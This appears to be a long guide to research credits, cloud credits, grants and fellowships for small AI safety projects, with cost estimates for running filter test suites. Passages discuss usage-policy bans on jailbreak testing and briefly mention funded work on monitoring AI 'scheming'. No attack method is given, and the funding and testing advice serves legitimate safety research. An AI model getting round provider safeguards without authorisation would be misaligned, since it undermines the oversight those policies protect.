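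The larger award has stricter terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require recipients to get written approval before publishing work that uses the company's services or materials, or that mentions the company. A paper on models trained with Tinker would normally do both. The terms don't set a deadline for the company's answer or specify grounds for refusal. Recipients also need approval for how they word their acknowledgment of the grant, which could be awkward if a journal requires them to disclose their funding.

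Recipients must release whatever they publish under an open licence. The company also gets a permanent right to use their research, including for training its own models. It does not promise to keep proposals confidential, and it will not pay the overhead charge that universities often add to research grants. An organisation can replace any of these terms by negotiating a separate agreement, so a university might get better terms than an individual.

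The volunteers could have applied as individuals, perhaps to fine-tune an open-weight model into a filter and test it with their suite. Since they missed the deadline, they could ask about an older scheme. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement offered grants starting at $5,000 for research and open-source software, though not specifically for safety, with applications assessed as they arrive.

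Other companies may offer comparable credits. Researchers who use models or cloud services from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI should ask the company about credits before paying full price.

### Why the usage policy still applies

Research credits bring no exemption from the usage policy, which restricts much of what a safety project may want to do.

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The volunteers' academic partner could argue that OpenAI solicited the tests by approving an application that described them. This seems reasonable, particularly as OpenAI lists red-teaming among the topics it wants to fund. But OpenAI does not define "unsolicited", and it tells credit recipients that the policies still apply to them. The partner should describe the harmful requests in the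 application and ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it allows them.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from deliberately bypassing a model's guardrails, including by instructing it to produce harmful outputs, unless Anthropic has authorised this in advance. Being approved for credits does not count as authorisation. If a user breaks the rules, Anthropic's staff may warn them, slow or limit the account, or close it. Anthropic doesn't publish what share of an account's prompts can break the rules before staff act. A blocked answer does not by itself mean that the user has broken the policy.

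Anthropic says it withholds exemptions from credit recipients to keep a free, high-volume programme sustainable. The problem is probably vetting. To exempt an applicant safely, staff would need to find out who the applicant is, what they plan to send and how they will store the answers, which staff can hardly do for thousands of applicants a month. If every award brought an exemption, people seeking help with something harmful would have a good reason to pose as researchers.

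Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) discusses only contracts with government customers. Researchers have to go through an Anthropic employee or the bug bounty instead. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners, but each exception covers only the use OpenAI has approved.

How much this matters to the volunteers depends on how they use the model. If they use it as a filter, they send it a harmful request and ask only whether the request should be blocked. The resulting label is unlikely to help anyone do harm, though automated monitoring could still flag the text. To test whether the model itself would refuse, they have to send the request as if they meant it. Adding jailbreaks to test the refusals would clearly break both companies' rules unless the volunteers had permission.

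If either volunteer were banned, they could lose access to the models as well as their unspent credits. Anthropic does not let a banned user return through a new account or someone else's, so the banned volunteer could not use the other's login. An appeal to OpenAI would take time and might fail.

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading models, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that researchers had to either wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts for good-faith work. The programmes now have fixed review dates, which helps a little. But researchers who win credits can still lose their accounts for good-faith work, which is the more serious problem.

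The volunteers can avoid much of the risk by sending their most harmful requests to an open-weight model on computers they control, and spending the credits on classifying requests and checking whether filters wrongly block harmless ones. They should also ask the company before using its model's answers to train a filter. Anthropic requires authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI prohibits using its outputs to train substitutes for its models or services, and it might well consider a new filter a substitute for its free moderation tool.

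### What $1,000 buys

Suppose the volunteers' suite now contains 5,000 short tests. Each test uses 1,500 input tokens, including the filter's written rules, and 500 output tokens, so one run uses 7.5 million input tokens and 2.5 million output tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a run costs $40, with $15 for input and $25 for output. The credits would pay for 25 runs, or about two a month for a year.

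Agent tests are far more expensive because the model works through each task in many steps, such as reading files and running commands, and the software usually resends the whole history at each step. If a task uses 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, 500 tasks use 200 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. At the same prices, the input costs $400 and the output $100, so $1,000 pays for two runs of all 500 tasks.

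If both prices double, to $4 and $20, a run of the short suite costs $80 and a run of the agent suite costs $1,000, which would use up the whole award. The most capable models can cost much more. At the $25 and $125 that Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview, which these credits don't cover, one run of the agent suite would cost $6,250.

Caching can lower these costs considerably. The provider keeps a processed copy of the text at the start of a request and charges less when a later request starts with the same text. Discounts vary between providers, and some charge extra to store the text. For a rough estimate, suppose cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and ignore any storage charge.

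Most of the input in the agent suite is repeated history. If 90% of it comes from the cache, the input for a run costs $76 instead of $400 at the lower prices, and the total falls from $500 to $176. Caching saves less in the short suite. If 1,000 of the 1,500 input tokens in each test are rules that never change, the input cost falls from $15 to $6, but the output still costs $25.

| Suite | Cost per run at $2 and $10 | Full runs for $1,000 | Cost per run at $4 and $20 | Full runs for $1,000 |
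|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 short tests | $40 | 25 | $80 | 12 |
| The same, with caching | $31 | 32 | $62 | 16 |
| 500 agent tasks | $500 | 2 | $1,000 | 1 |
| The same, with caching | $176 | 5 | $352 | 2 |

These figures optimistically assume that everything works the first time. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so careful testers often repeat each test. Five attempts per test would cut the 25 runs to five. Comparing four models would divide the budget again, and bugs in the test software can waste whole runs.

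The volunteers can make the credits last longer by testing a random sample after small changes and running the full suite only for releases. A sample of 500 short tests costs $4 at the lower prices. It measures the filter's overall success rate to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about 1.4 points for 5,000 tests. The smaller sample is accurate enough to detect a change that badly damages a filter, but not to rank two filters that perform almost equally well.

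$1,000 is a normal amount for a small safety project. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants that averaged about $650, mostly for computing and API credits. Companies spend far more on researchers they have selected more carefully. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) puts the fellowship's computing budget at roughly $15,000 a month, so a fellow could spend $1,000 in two days.

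### Why natural scientists get more

Anthropic offers natural scientists up to 50 times its normal safety award. In *Expanding support for scientists*, it invited any researcher to apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed its previous limit of $20,000 over six months. It is also giving scientists 10,000 places on free or discounted Claude subscriptions.

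OpenAI's offer to scientists is harder to compare because it provides ChatGPT access instead of API credits. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that each participant would get a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month plan, worth about $2,400. A researcher can also invite four colleagues, so a group of five could get up to $12,000 of access if all receive the same plan. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India* reported that OpenAI had doubled its goal to 200,000 researchers, though the Indian awards are for the cheaper Plus plan.

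Google's credits for European scientists are also larger than either company's safety awards. The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* describes $3 million in cloud credits for up to 200 researchers, or $15,000 each if all places are filled. The European Commission manages the selection.

Thinking Machines Lab has no comparable scheme for natural scientists, but its *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* provide for cash grants of $100,000 for interactivity research. These grants are worth twice the maximum value of its safety credits and are much more flexible.

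Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains why its safety awards are smaller. Anthropic says it wants to "radically accelerate scientific discovery" and to support research that needs a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says that the benefits of advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs. These are good reasons to support scientists, but they don't explain the gap, because agent tests also need a lot of computing and independent safety researchers are rarely well resourced.

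The number of applicants doesn't explain it either, at least at Anthropic, which described both of its credit programmes as free and high-volume. The companies may expect scientists to become paying customers or to make discoveries that bring good publicity.

Anthropic's published rules also give it more in return for science credits than for safety credits. Recipients of science credits must let Anthropic train models on everything they send and receive, and must take part in surveys and interviews (Anthropic, 2026). The safety programme's page lists no such conditions. A university group doing safety research might still try the science programme, since Anthropic listed computer science among its fields in July. The group would have to follow the same usage policy, and the training clause could spoil a test suite. If Anthropic trained a later model on the suite's requests, that model might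 score well only because it had seen the test before.

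## Credits for startups and open-source maintainers

A small safety startup without investors can get roughly $1,000 to $5,000 in credits from each of the three largest cloud providers, which advertise maximums of $150,000 to $350,000. An open-source project with no company behind it can expect less. Applicants mostly have to seem likely to become customers. They don't have to argue that their work makes AI safer, because these programmes are open to many kinds of software business.

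| Programme | Advertised maximum | Without an investor | Main test for the smaller amount | Expiry of the smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google for Startups Cloud Program | $350,000 | $2,000 | Founded in the last two years, with a working product and plans to seek venture capital | One year |
| AWS Activate | $200,000, or more by invitation | $1,000, or up to $5,000 over time | Self-funded, founded in the last ten years, with a working website | Usually one to two years |
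| Microsoft for Startups | $150,000 | $5,000, or more with sustained use | An early-stage startup selling to businesses | 90 days for the first $1,000, 180 days for the other $4,000 |
| NVIDIA Inception | None stated | Discounts and partner offers | Incorporated, less than ten years old, with a developer and a website | None stated |
| Claude Startups (full) | $100,000 in extra API credits | $1,000 in API credits and a year of team seats | Founded in the last five years or funded in the last two | Six months for the credits |

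### Cloud credits for startups

Google advertises the largest credits and sets the strictest conditions. Google Cloud's *Extend your runway with support that grows with you* offers up to $2,000 in credits to young companies that plan to seek venture capital and up to $200,000 to companies that already have it. Government grants, prizes, crowdfunding and money from individual investors don't count towards eligibility for the larger amount, so a safety startup funded only by a public research grant could get at most $2,000.

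The $350,000 is for startups that make Gemini, Google's family of models, a foundation of their main product. According to Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups*, credits cover all of their eligible usage in the first year, up to $250,000, and 20% in the second, up to $100,000. To collect the full $100,000, a startup would have to use $500,000 of services in the second year and pay for $400,000 of them itself. A company that tests filters from several developers would struggle to describe Gemini as the foundation of its product.

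Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has looser requirements. According to its guide to the credits (AWS, 2026), a self-funded startup can apply for $1,000, and some get up to $5,000 over time. The larger package requires a code from an investor, an accelerator (a training programme for new companies) or another organisation that works with AWS. The guide gives a maximum of $200,000 for this package, but AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits* gave $100,000, so applicants should check the current figure. AWS usually answers within ten business days.

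Under the programme's terms, AWS excludes organisations that a government controls or substantially funds. This could affect safety startups in particular, because a startup that gets most of its income from a public research grant may be ineligible even if it is privately owned.

Microsoft offers startups without investors that are new to Azure, its cloud, $1,000 in credits to use within 90 days, and another $4,000 to use within 180 days once it has verified their business. It then adds credits, up to a total of $150,000, for startups that adopt more Azure services and keep using them. Startups that come through a partner investor have two years to use their credits and can't get an extension.

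The short deadlines greatly reduce what a small project gets. Suppose a startup runs a suite of 5,000 short tests twice a month, at the $40 a run calculated earlier. It uses $240 of credits in the first 90 days and $480 in the next 180. The other $4,280 expires. The startup could waste less by saving its most expensive tests, such as the agent tasks that cost $500 a run, for those months.

Larger awards can also expire unused. In *Expiring Microsoft startup hub credits worth $12000 in 2 months*, a Microsoft forum post, Yadav (2026) asked how to keep the rest of a $25,000 award. The startup had more than half of it left but had no investor who could provide the code needed for a longer offer.

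NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, has a free startup programme called Inception and takes no equity in its members. It gives them training, introductions to investors, and rebates on some hardware bought from other suppliers. Members can also request free cloud credits from NVIDIA's partners, but NVIDIA does not state an amount. The programme could help a startup that runs open-weight models on its own machines, but it would do little for one that only buys API calls.

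### Startup credits from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic expanded its Claude Startups programme on 6 October 2026. Mint reported that the offer was worth up to $7,000 and that applicants did not need venture capital. The offer included $1,000 in API credits and a year of Claude Team, a subscription for organisations, with up to five of the more expensive Premium seats. The credits expire after six months, according to *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team* (Hale, 2026).

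The programme filled within a week, according to *Darmowy rok z Claude’em rozszedł się w 7 dni*, from the Polish outlet Wprost. Anthropic's *Claude Startups* page says the company is not accepting new applications and did not take forward those still under review. Founders can subscribe to a newsletter to hear about the next intake. The page also advertises up to $45,000 in discounts and credits, but these are for products from other companies that build with Claude, so they don't add to a founder's testing budget.

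Members with a partner investor may be able to get up to $100,000 in additional API credits, but they can receive much less. In July 2025, Glasswing Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm unrelated to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, offered its companies $1,500 and higher rate limits. The *Claude for Startups Program* from Amii, a Canadian AI institute, offers up to $30,000 to companies in two of the institute's programmes. Founders can ask their investor or accelerator for its figure before budgeting.

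OpenAI does not seem to have an open programme of this kind, as Gupta's directory page suggested. *AI credits for startups in 2026*, by the software vendor Fin, describes an OpenAI programme that gave each participant $50,000 in API credits and mentoring, but applications for its second intake closed in January 2026. Startups can ask OpenAI whether it plans another intake, and can meanwhile use its models with credits from Microsoft or AWS.

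### Which models the credits pay for

A project that compares models should check what the credits cover before looking at the amount. AWS credits are the most flexible because they pay for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and others on Amazon's Bedrock service. Google's credits cover only its own models, though members of its upper tier can get a separate $10,000 for Claude, according to *Claude startup credits while the cohort is full*. Anthropic's startup credits work only on its own API, so they can't pay for Claude through any of the three clouds.

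Microsoft's rules are the easiest to misread. Its credits cover models that Azure sells directly, including OpenAI's, but exclude all models from Anthropic and Hugging Face and some from Meta, Mistral AI and Cohere. Developers can switch on many of the excluded models from the same Azure menu, and are then billed separately. In *Azure AI Foundry presents third-party AI models as native Azure services*, Sevriukov (2026) described a €999.60 bill for using Claude this way and complained that nothing on the screen had warned that the credits didn't apply.

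Open-weight models can partly make up for the models that startup credits exclude. MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models Available to Startups on Azure Foundry* reports that eligible startup credits can pay for 26 open-weight models, from developers including DeepSeek, Qwen and Google. A safety startup could run its routine tests on one of these and pay cash only for the excluded models.

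Azure credits can also pay for GitHub Actions, which runs tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. The startup has to link its Azure account to GitHub first.

### What the companies ask in return

Under the startup terms described here, companies don't have to give up equity or hand over their research, but AWS has some requirements that could cause problems for a safety project.

Members of Activate allow AWS to use their name and logo in customer lists and brochures, but AWS's terms for promotional credits require recipients to get written consent before publicly disclosing the credits. Recipients also must not imply that AWS endorses them. A researcher who thanked AWS for credits in a paper could technically break the consent rule, even if the journal required funding disclosure. It would be sensible to ask for consent to a standard funding statement when accepting the credits.

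A confidentiality clause in the same terms could cause a bigger problem. Recipients must keep "in strict confidence" anything they learn about AWS's services by using them, including information about security. Read literally, this would stop a project from publishing flaws it found in Amazon's own safety filters. It is less clear whether the clause covers other developers' models on Bedrock. AWS might never enforce it against a careful researcher, but anyone who wants to test Amazon's services should either get written permission to publish before testing or avoid using AWS credits.

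Google and Microsoft mainly want startups to use their services. Google expects Gemini to be central to an AI startup's product, and Microsoft releases more credits to startups that use more of Azure. These conditions reward a startup for building on one company's services, which makes it harder to switch later, but they don't stop anyone from publishing.

### Whether a small safety tool qualifies

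The two volunteers would struggle to qualify for most of these programmes. NVIDIA would reject them because they have no company, and they don't meet Google's test because they aren't planning to seek venture capital.

The volunteers could get further with Microsoft, which sends applicants without an investor's code straight to a form for opening an Azure account. The form asks for personal details and a payment card, and they could probably complete it and receive the first $1,000. But Microsoft intends the programme for startups that sell to other businesses, and the volunteers sell nothing, so they should ask whether an open-source project is eligible. They would be unlikely to pass the business check for the other $4,000. AWS does not list incorporation as a requirement for its $1,000, but it describes the applicants as startups.

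A company that sells a safety filter would have much better chances, even with no investors and few customers. It could reasonably expect $1,000 from AWS and $5,000 from Microsoft, plus $2,000 from Google if it planned to raise venture capital. The total is $8,000, or eight times the usual safety award from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the company would have to split its work between three clouds to use all the credits, and that might take more time than they are worth.

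A founder's choice of legal form affects which credits their project can get. Google excludes nonprofits from both tiers of its startup programme, and Microsoft limits its investor offer to for-profit companies. But nonprofits find it easier to get grants, so most safety projects would be wrong to become businesses just for the credits.

### Cloud credits for academics and nonprofits

AWS offers separate credits for research and for nonprofits. Both normally expire after a year, and AWS may publicly name the recipients. Research credits can pay only for academic research or research-focused projects, not for an institution's administrative computing. Nonprofits must register their AWS account under their own internet domain, so they can't use a volunteer's personal account.

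Neither kind of credit covers bills from before the award. Researchers have to register a payment card, which AWS charges once the credits run out or expire. AWS asks those who apply for more research credit to describe their results so far, so it helps to keep a record of what the first award paid for, such as the number of models tested and any papers or code that followed.

AWS sometimes gives credits for a specific project with agreed milestones. A recipient doing that project for a government body or a public university must tell the client about the credits and their amount, pass on their full value as a discount, and make sure they don't improperly influence its own objectivity. These conditions would matter to a safety group that a public agency has hired to compare cloud providers' filters.

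Google Cloud and Microsoft have also given credits for academic research, separately from their startup programmes. Researchers can check the current rules with their university's computing office, which may already have an agreement with one of the companies. Those who need Claude rather than cloud computing can apply for Anthropic's science credits, described earlier, which are also available to researchers at nonprofits.

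### Offers to open-source maintainers

Anthropic and OpenAI assess maintainers using criteria such as downloads and the number of dependent projects, which suit popular code libraries much better than new test suites. When developers install a library as part of their own product, they add to its public count of dependent projects. But they may run a test suite by hand or copy its files, and nobody will see that they used it.

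The volunteers can make this use more visible by publishing the suite as a package that other projects install for their automated tests, so that it appears in those projects' lists of dependencies. They can also ask known users to say publicly that they run it before each release. An application for an exception would probably be stronger if it named three well-known safety filters that depend on the suite than if it cited a few hundred GitHub stars, which people can give without using the software.

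A maintainer should also check whether the offer covers API usage or only a subscription. A Claude or ChatGPT subscription helps with writing code, reviewing contributions and answering bug reports, but the maintainer may still have to pay for the test suite's API calls. If a project needs both, research credits from Anthropic could cover the tests while a subscription covers the programming.

GitHub has long run free automated tests for public projects, and AWS has given some open-source projects promotional credits. GitHub's offer would save the volunteers the cost of a server, but not of the model calls, which make up most of their bill.

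OpenAI's largest commitment in this area is unlikely to help startups or open-source maintainers. On 3 September 2026 it promised $1 billion for Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes as subsidised access to cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support. The support will first go to US operators of essential services, including water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI said it planned to expand the scheme to partner countries within weeks.

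That list does not mention open-source maintainers. Some might benefit indirectly, for example if a water utility uses the tools to find a flaw in their software and sends them a fix. A maintainer whose code runs in many essential services could make a good case for direct help. The volunteers' suite tests AI filters and has few users, so they would have a weak case even if OpenAI opened the scheme to maintainers. "Subsidised" may mean cheaper rather than free, so an organisation should ask the price before joining.

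### What happens when credits expire

Suppose the volunteers had incorporated, recruited three colleagues, and joined Claude Startups before it filled. They take all five Premium seats and use $150 of API calls a month. The credits cover $900 of usage in the first six months, and the remaining $100 expires. They then pay $900 at list price for the rest of the year.

The seats are free for that first year. Wprost gives their price as $100 a month each with annual billing, so five cost $6,000 in the second year. API calls cost another $1,800, which brings the startup's bill to $7,800, up from $900 in the first year, even though its use of Claude hasn't increased.

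The team can avoid most of that increase by deciding early which seats it needs. If its members mainly use the API, they can drop the subscription and pay $1,800. Dropping it will be much harder once they rely on the seats for daily programming, so the team should budget for the second-year price from the start.

Cloud credits can end more abruptly, because the provider then starts charging the customer's card. AWS sends warnings 60 and 30 days before credits expire, and when a customer has used 75% of them. Microsoft's guidance is less clear. Its application guide says that protection against unexpected charges is on by default for the first $1,000, while its guide to using credits says that accounts move automatically to standard prices when the credits run out. It is safer for recipients to check the setting and set a budget alert than to rely on either description.

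Recipients should not assume credits will last until their expiry date. AWS, for example, reserves the right to cancel promotional credits at any time. A project that has promised a funder results by a certain month should therefore run its essential tests first.

### The cost of changing provider

Companies give credits partly because customers tend to stay. Wprost notes that firms that start building on one model often keep using it, and AWS's terms describe promotional credit as "an incentive to use our Services". When the credits end, a project can pay the list price or move to another provider, which may be offering new credits.

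Moving the software is often the easier part. The project has to rewrite the code that sends requests, copy its data and adjust its prompts, since instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. If it uses the provider's own database or monitoring tools, it must replace those too. Cloud providers may also charge for transferring large amounts of data out, but a few thousand text prompts take up far too little space for this to matter.

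For a safety project, the harder part is keeping its results comparable. Suppose the volunteers use one company's model to judge whether each answer in their tests is harmful. If they switch to another company's model, the scores may change even though the filters have not. To check, they would need to run both models on the same 5,000 answers and read the ones the two models label differently. If those were 4% of the total, the volunteers would have 200 answers to read. At three minutes each, that would take ten hours, which is a bigger burden for two volunteers than paying about $40 for another run.

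Startups and maintainers can make it easier to switch providers by planning for it at the start. If all requests to a model go through one small part of the code, they only have to change the provider there. They should keep the prompts, answers and scores as ordinary files somewhere that doesn't depend on the credits, and record the exact model version and settings for every run. Without that record, they won't be able to tell whether a filter improved or the model judging it changed.

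It also helps to test a second provider's model regularly. At the prices used earlier, a sample of 500 tests costs $4, so the volunteers could run one every month for less than $50 a year. This would show them early on how far the two models disagree and keep the code for the second provider working.

An open-weight model is the best choice for the judge if it is accurate enough. The volunteers can run the same version on any cloud or on their own computer, and no company can withdraw the copy they have downloaded. Its judgments may be somewhat worse than those of the best commercial models, but for tracking a filter over several years, a judge that never changes is probably more useful than a slightly more accurate one that its developer may retire.

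Bedrock and similar services let a project switch between many developers' models with few code changes, but the project then depends on one provider (Amazon, in Bedrock's case) for all of them. This is fine while AWS credits last. About two months before they expire, when the first warning arrives, the project should run its full suite somewhere else and compare the price, while it still has time to move.

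## Grants and fellowships paid for by AI companies

AI companies have helped pay for safety grants of up to £1 million, but both main funds seem closed to new applicants as of late November 2026. The clearest opening is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to work on Anthropic's research questions rather than continue their own projects.

| Channel | Who pays | Who chooses | What recipients get | Late November 2026 |
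|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own research grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | Money or API credits, depending on the call | Mental health call closed; check whether the cybersecurity form is still active |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and several philanthropic donors | An independent administrator until 2025, now the companies' association | More than $450,000 on average in the second round | No open call listed |
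| Alignment Project | The UK government, AI companies, foundations and others | A panel run by a government institute, with possible scoring by funders | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes partly in credits | Closed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI | Stipend, API credits and a mentor | First cohort runs until February 2027 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Anthropic | Stipend, computing budget and a mentor | Open, with rolling applications |
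| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | No standard amount stated | Mailing list for grant opportunities |

### Who chooses the grantees

When a company runs its own grant scheme, it picks the topic, reads the proposals and pays the winners. This can be quick because nobody else has to agree. It also lets the company leave out topics it doesn't want studied.

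Companies can instead pool their money and give it to an independent administrator, which chooses the grantees and pays them. A grantee can then criticise one company with less fear of losing the grant, since that company can't cancel it by itself.

A company can also add money to a government fund. Officials then run the selection under public rules, which usually means more paperwork and a longer wait. The companies may still have some say, as they do in the British fund described below.

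### Grants that OpenAI awards itself

OpenAI has run several grant schemes on topics it chose. For its programme on AI and mental health, a panel of internal researchers and experts reviewed proposals as they arrived. OpenAI accepted proposals until 19 December 2025 and promised to notify the winners by 15 January 2026.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants for 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience, all led by independent organisations. According to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the grants followed a promise to support people who would test, challenge and build on the company's policy proposals. Critics of those proposals could therefore have won grants, but OpenAI chose the recipients.

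The scheme closest to the two volunteers' work is OpenAI's *Cybersecurity grant program*. Applicants can use its form to request a full research grant or only API credits, with a proposal of up to 3,000 words. The volunteers should ask whether OpenAI is still reviewing proposals before writing one that long.

Applicants must also accept that OpenAI may already be working on similar ideas or may do so later. Someone with an unpublished method should explain what it achieves and leave out the details another developer would need to copy it.

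OpenAI no longer offers its best-known safety grants, the Superalignment Fast Grants, though older lists of AI safety funders may still include them. It announced the $10 million program in December 2023 to fund research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team that May. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave the University of California, Berkeley $950,000 for superalignment research in 2024.

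### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the main example of companies pooling money for safety research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund started in October 2023 and totals more than $10 million. The Forum is an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four companies support the fund, as do Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

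The AI Safety Fund gave a total of more than $5 million to 11 grantees in its second round, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The average grant was more than $450,000. The fund had received over 100 proposals, so fewer than 11% succeeded.

The round covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Apollo Research won a grant to build monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly works towards goals its developers did not intend. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. These projects resemble the volunteers' test suite, but all 11 grantees are organisations, four of them universities. The volunteers would probably have needed an organisation to apply on their behalf.

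#### From Meridian to the companies' own association

The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund at first. An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian Prime. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

Under Meridian, the companies paid a body that they did not run, and that body dealt with the researchers. The companies' own association now deals with them, so by the definition used here, the fund no longer has an independent administrator. A grantee is still better protected than one funded by a single company, because the Forum has several members and philanthropic donors also paid into the fund. But a grantee whose results embarrass the whole industry now has to report them to the industry's association.

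It isn't clear who chose the second-round grantees. The call for proposals closed in January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge, but the Forum announced the results on 11 December, six months after Meridian said it would close. The Forum credits a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers.

Applicants waited about eleven months for that public announcement. The change of administrator may explain some of the delay. The Forum also wrote that the grantees had already received the money, so at least some must have learned the result earlier. Even so, a small project should not promise anyone a salary based on an application like this.

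The fund may not have much left, since its second round used roughly half of the stated total and it had already made a first round of grants. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security. It does not list an open call, but researchers with a suitable project can ask whether it accepts proposals. A proposal on one specific problem would suit the fund better than a request for general running costs, which the Forum is unlikely to cover.

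### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on alignment and on controlling systems that don't behave as intended. It started with more than £15 million. Anthropic and AWS were its first corporate backers, and AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

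By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about 21%, and that Microsoft also joined. Other backers include foundations, private investors, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

#### How AISI selected projects

Applicants began with a short expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by AISI, allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, another 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier research. AISI assessed whether each project was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it.

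AISI planned to finish this stage within a week of the deadline. It received more than 800 applications, so reviewers must have had little time for each one unless many arrived early. Making the main idea clear in the first few lines would therefore help applicants in any future round.

Applicants who passed then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a "Research Sponsor", an expert AISI assigned to them. A separate panel judged the proposals, so sponsors did not assess work they had helped to write.

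AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the number of projects at each stage:

| Stage | Projects | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | More than 800 | |
| Shortlist | 101 | Under 13% of all applicants |
| Grant | 60 | 59% of the shortlist, or at most 7.5% of all applicants |

The first stage was the most competitive. Shortlisted applicants had a better than even chance of being funded, which made the four weeks of further work worthwhile for most teams.

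The average award was about £450,000. If the £27 million includes the £5 million in cloud credits, the average cash award was nearer £370,000. At the overall success rate, the expected value of an application was around £34,000 (7.5% of £450,000), a good return on a 1,200-word form. Stronger teams had better odds.

#### How much say the companies had

Government officials ran the selection, but under AISI's guidance, each funder could also review and score applications by its own criteria and issue grant agreements with terms different from the government's. Grantees should therefore find out who is funding them and read that funder's terms on publication and ownership before accepting.

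OpenAI seems to have had little influence over the first round. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not affect the selection process and only paid for more projects that had already been reviewed. This is plausible, because OpenAI joined late. Its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at the average award. Anthropic and AWS were in the coalition from the start, so they had more opportunity to influence which projects were chosen, though AISI does not report that either did.

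Another possible conflict of interest involves the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. One of the projects AISI highlighted comes from LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The advisory board may have had no part in the decision, since AISI describes separate expert reviewers and a moderation board. AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled the overlap.

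#### Eligibility and payment

AISI's *How to apply* web page invited universities, startups, nonprofits and independent teams from anywhere in the world, but the fuller guidance required applicants to name an academic institution, a registered nonprofit or a business, and to give its registration number. The two volunteers could not have done this without a host organisation. Businesses also had to accept additional terms from the funders.

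The volunteers' topic might have been a problem too, because testing filters is closer to preventing misuse than to alignment. Their case would have been stronger if they had also tested whether filters catch dangerous actions that an AI agent takes on its own.

AISI normally pays successful applicants monthly in arrears, and only after they report on agreed milestones. A small nonprofit that wins £120,000 for a year's work and spends £10,000 a month must therefore find the first £10,000 itself, and more if its report is late or AISI takes time to process the payment. A university can easily cover that, but a new charity may not be able to. AISI considers paying in advance in exceptional cases, so a small organisation may want to ask for this while negotiating its budget.

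#### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, AISI's website *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

On 24 October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article mentions no new grants for outside researchers, so projects can't count on a second round in 2027 until AISI announces one. AISI posts new schemes on the grants page of its website.

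The broken timetable also shows that a company's pledge to a shared fund does not guarantee that researchers can apply for the money. In February, OpenAI and Microsoft could truthfully say that they supported independent alignment research, but by the summer new applicants had no way to apply for that support.

### Fellowships

A fellowship pays a person for a few months' work, usually with a mentor from the company. It is better suited to someone who wants to enter the field than to a project that needs steady funding.

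| Programme | Length | Pay | Meant for | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly five months | Monthly stipend | Researchers, engineers and practitioners | 3 May 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months | Weekly stipend | Technically able people, with or without a PhD | Rolling; 18 October for the January 2027 cohort |
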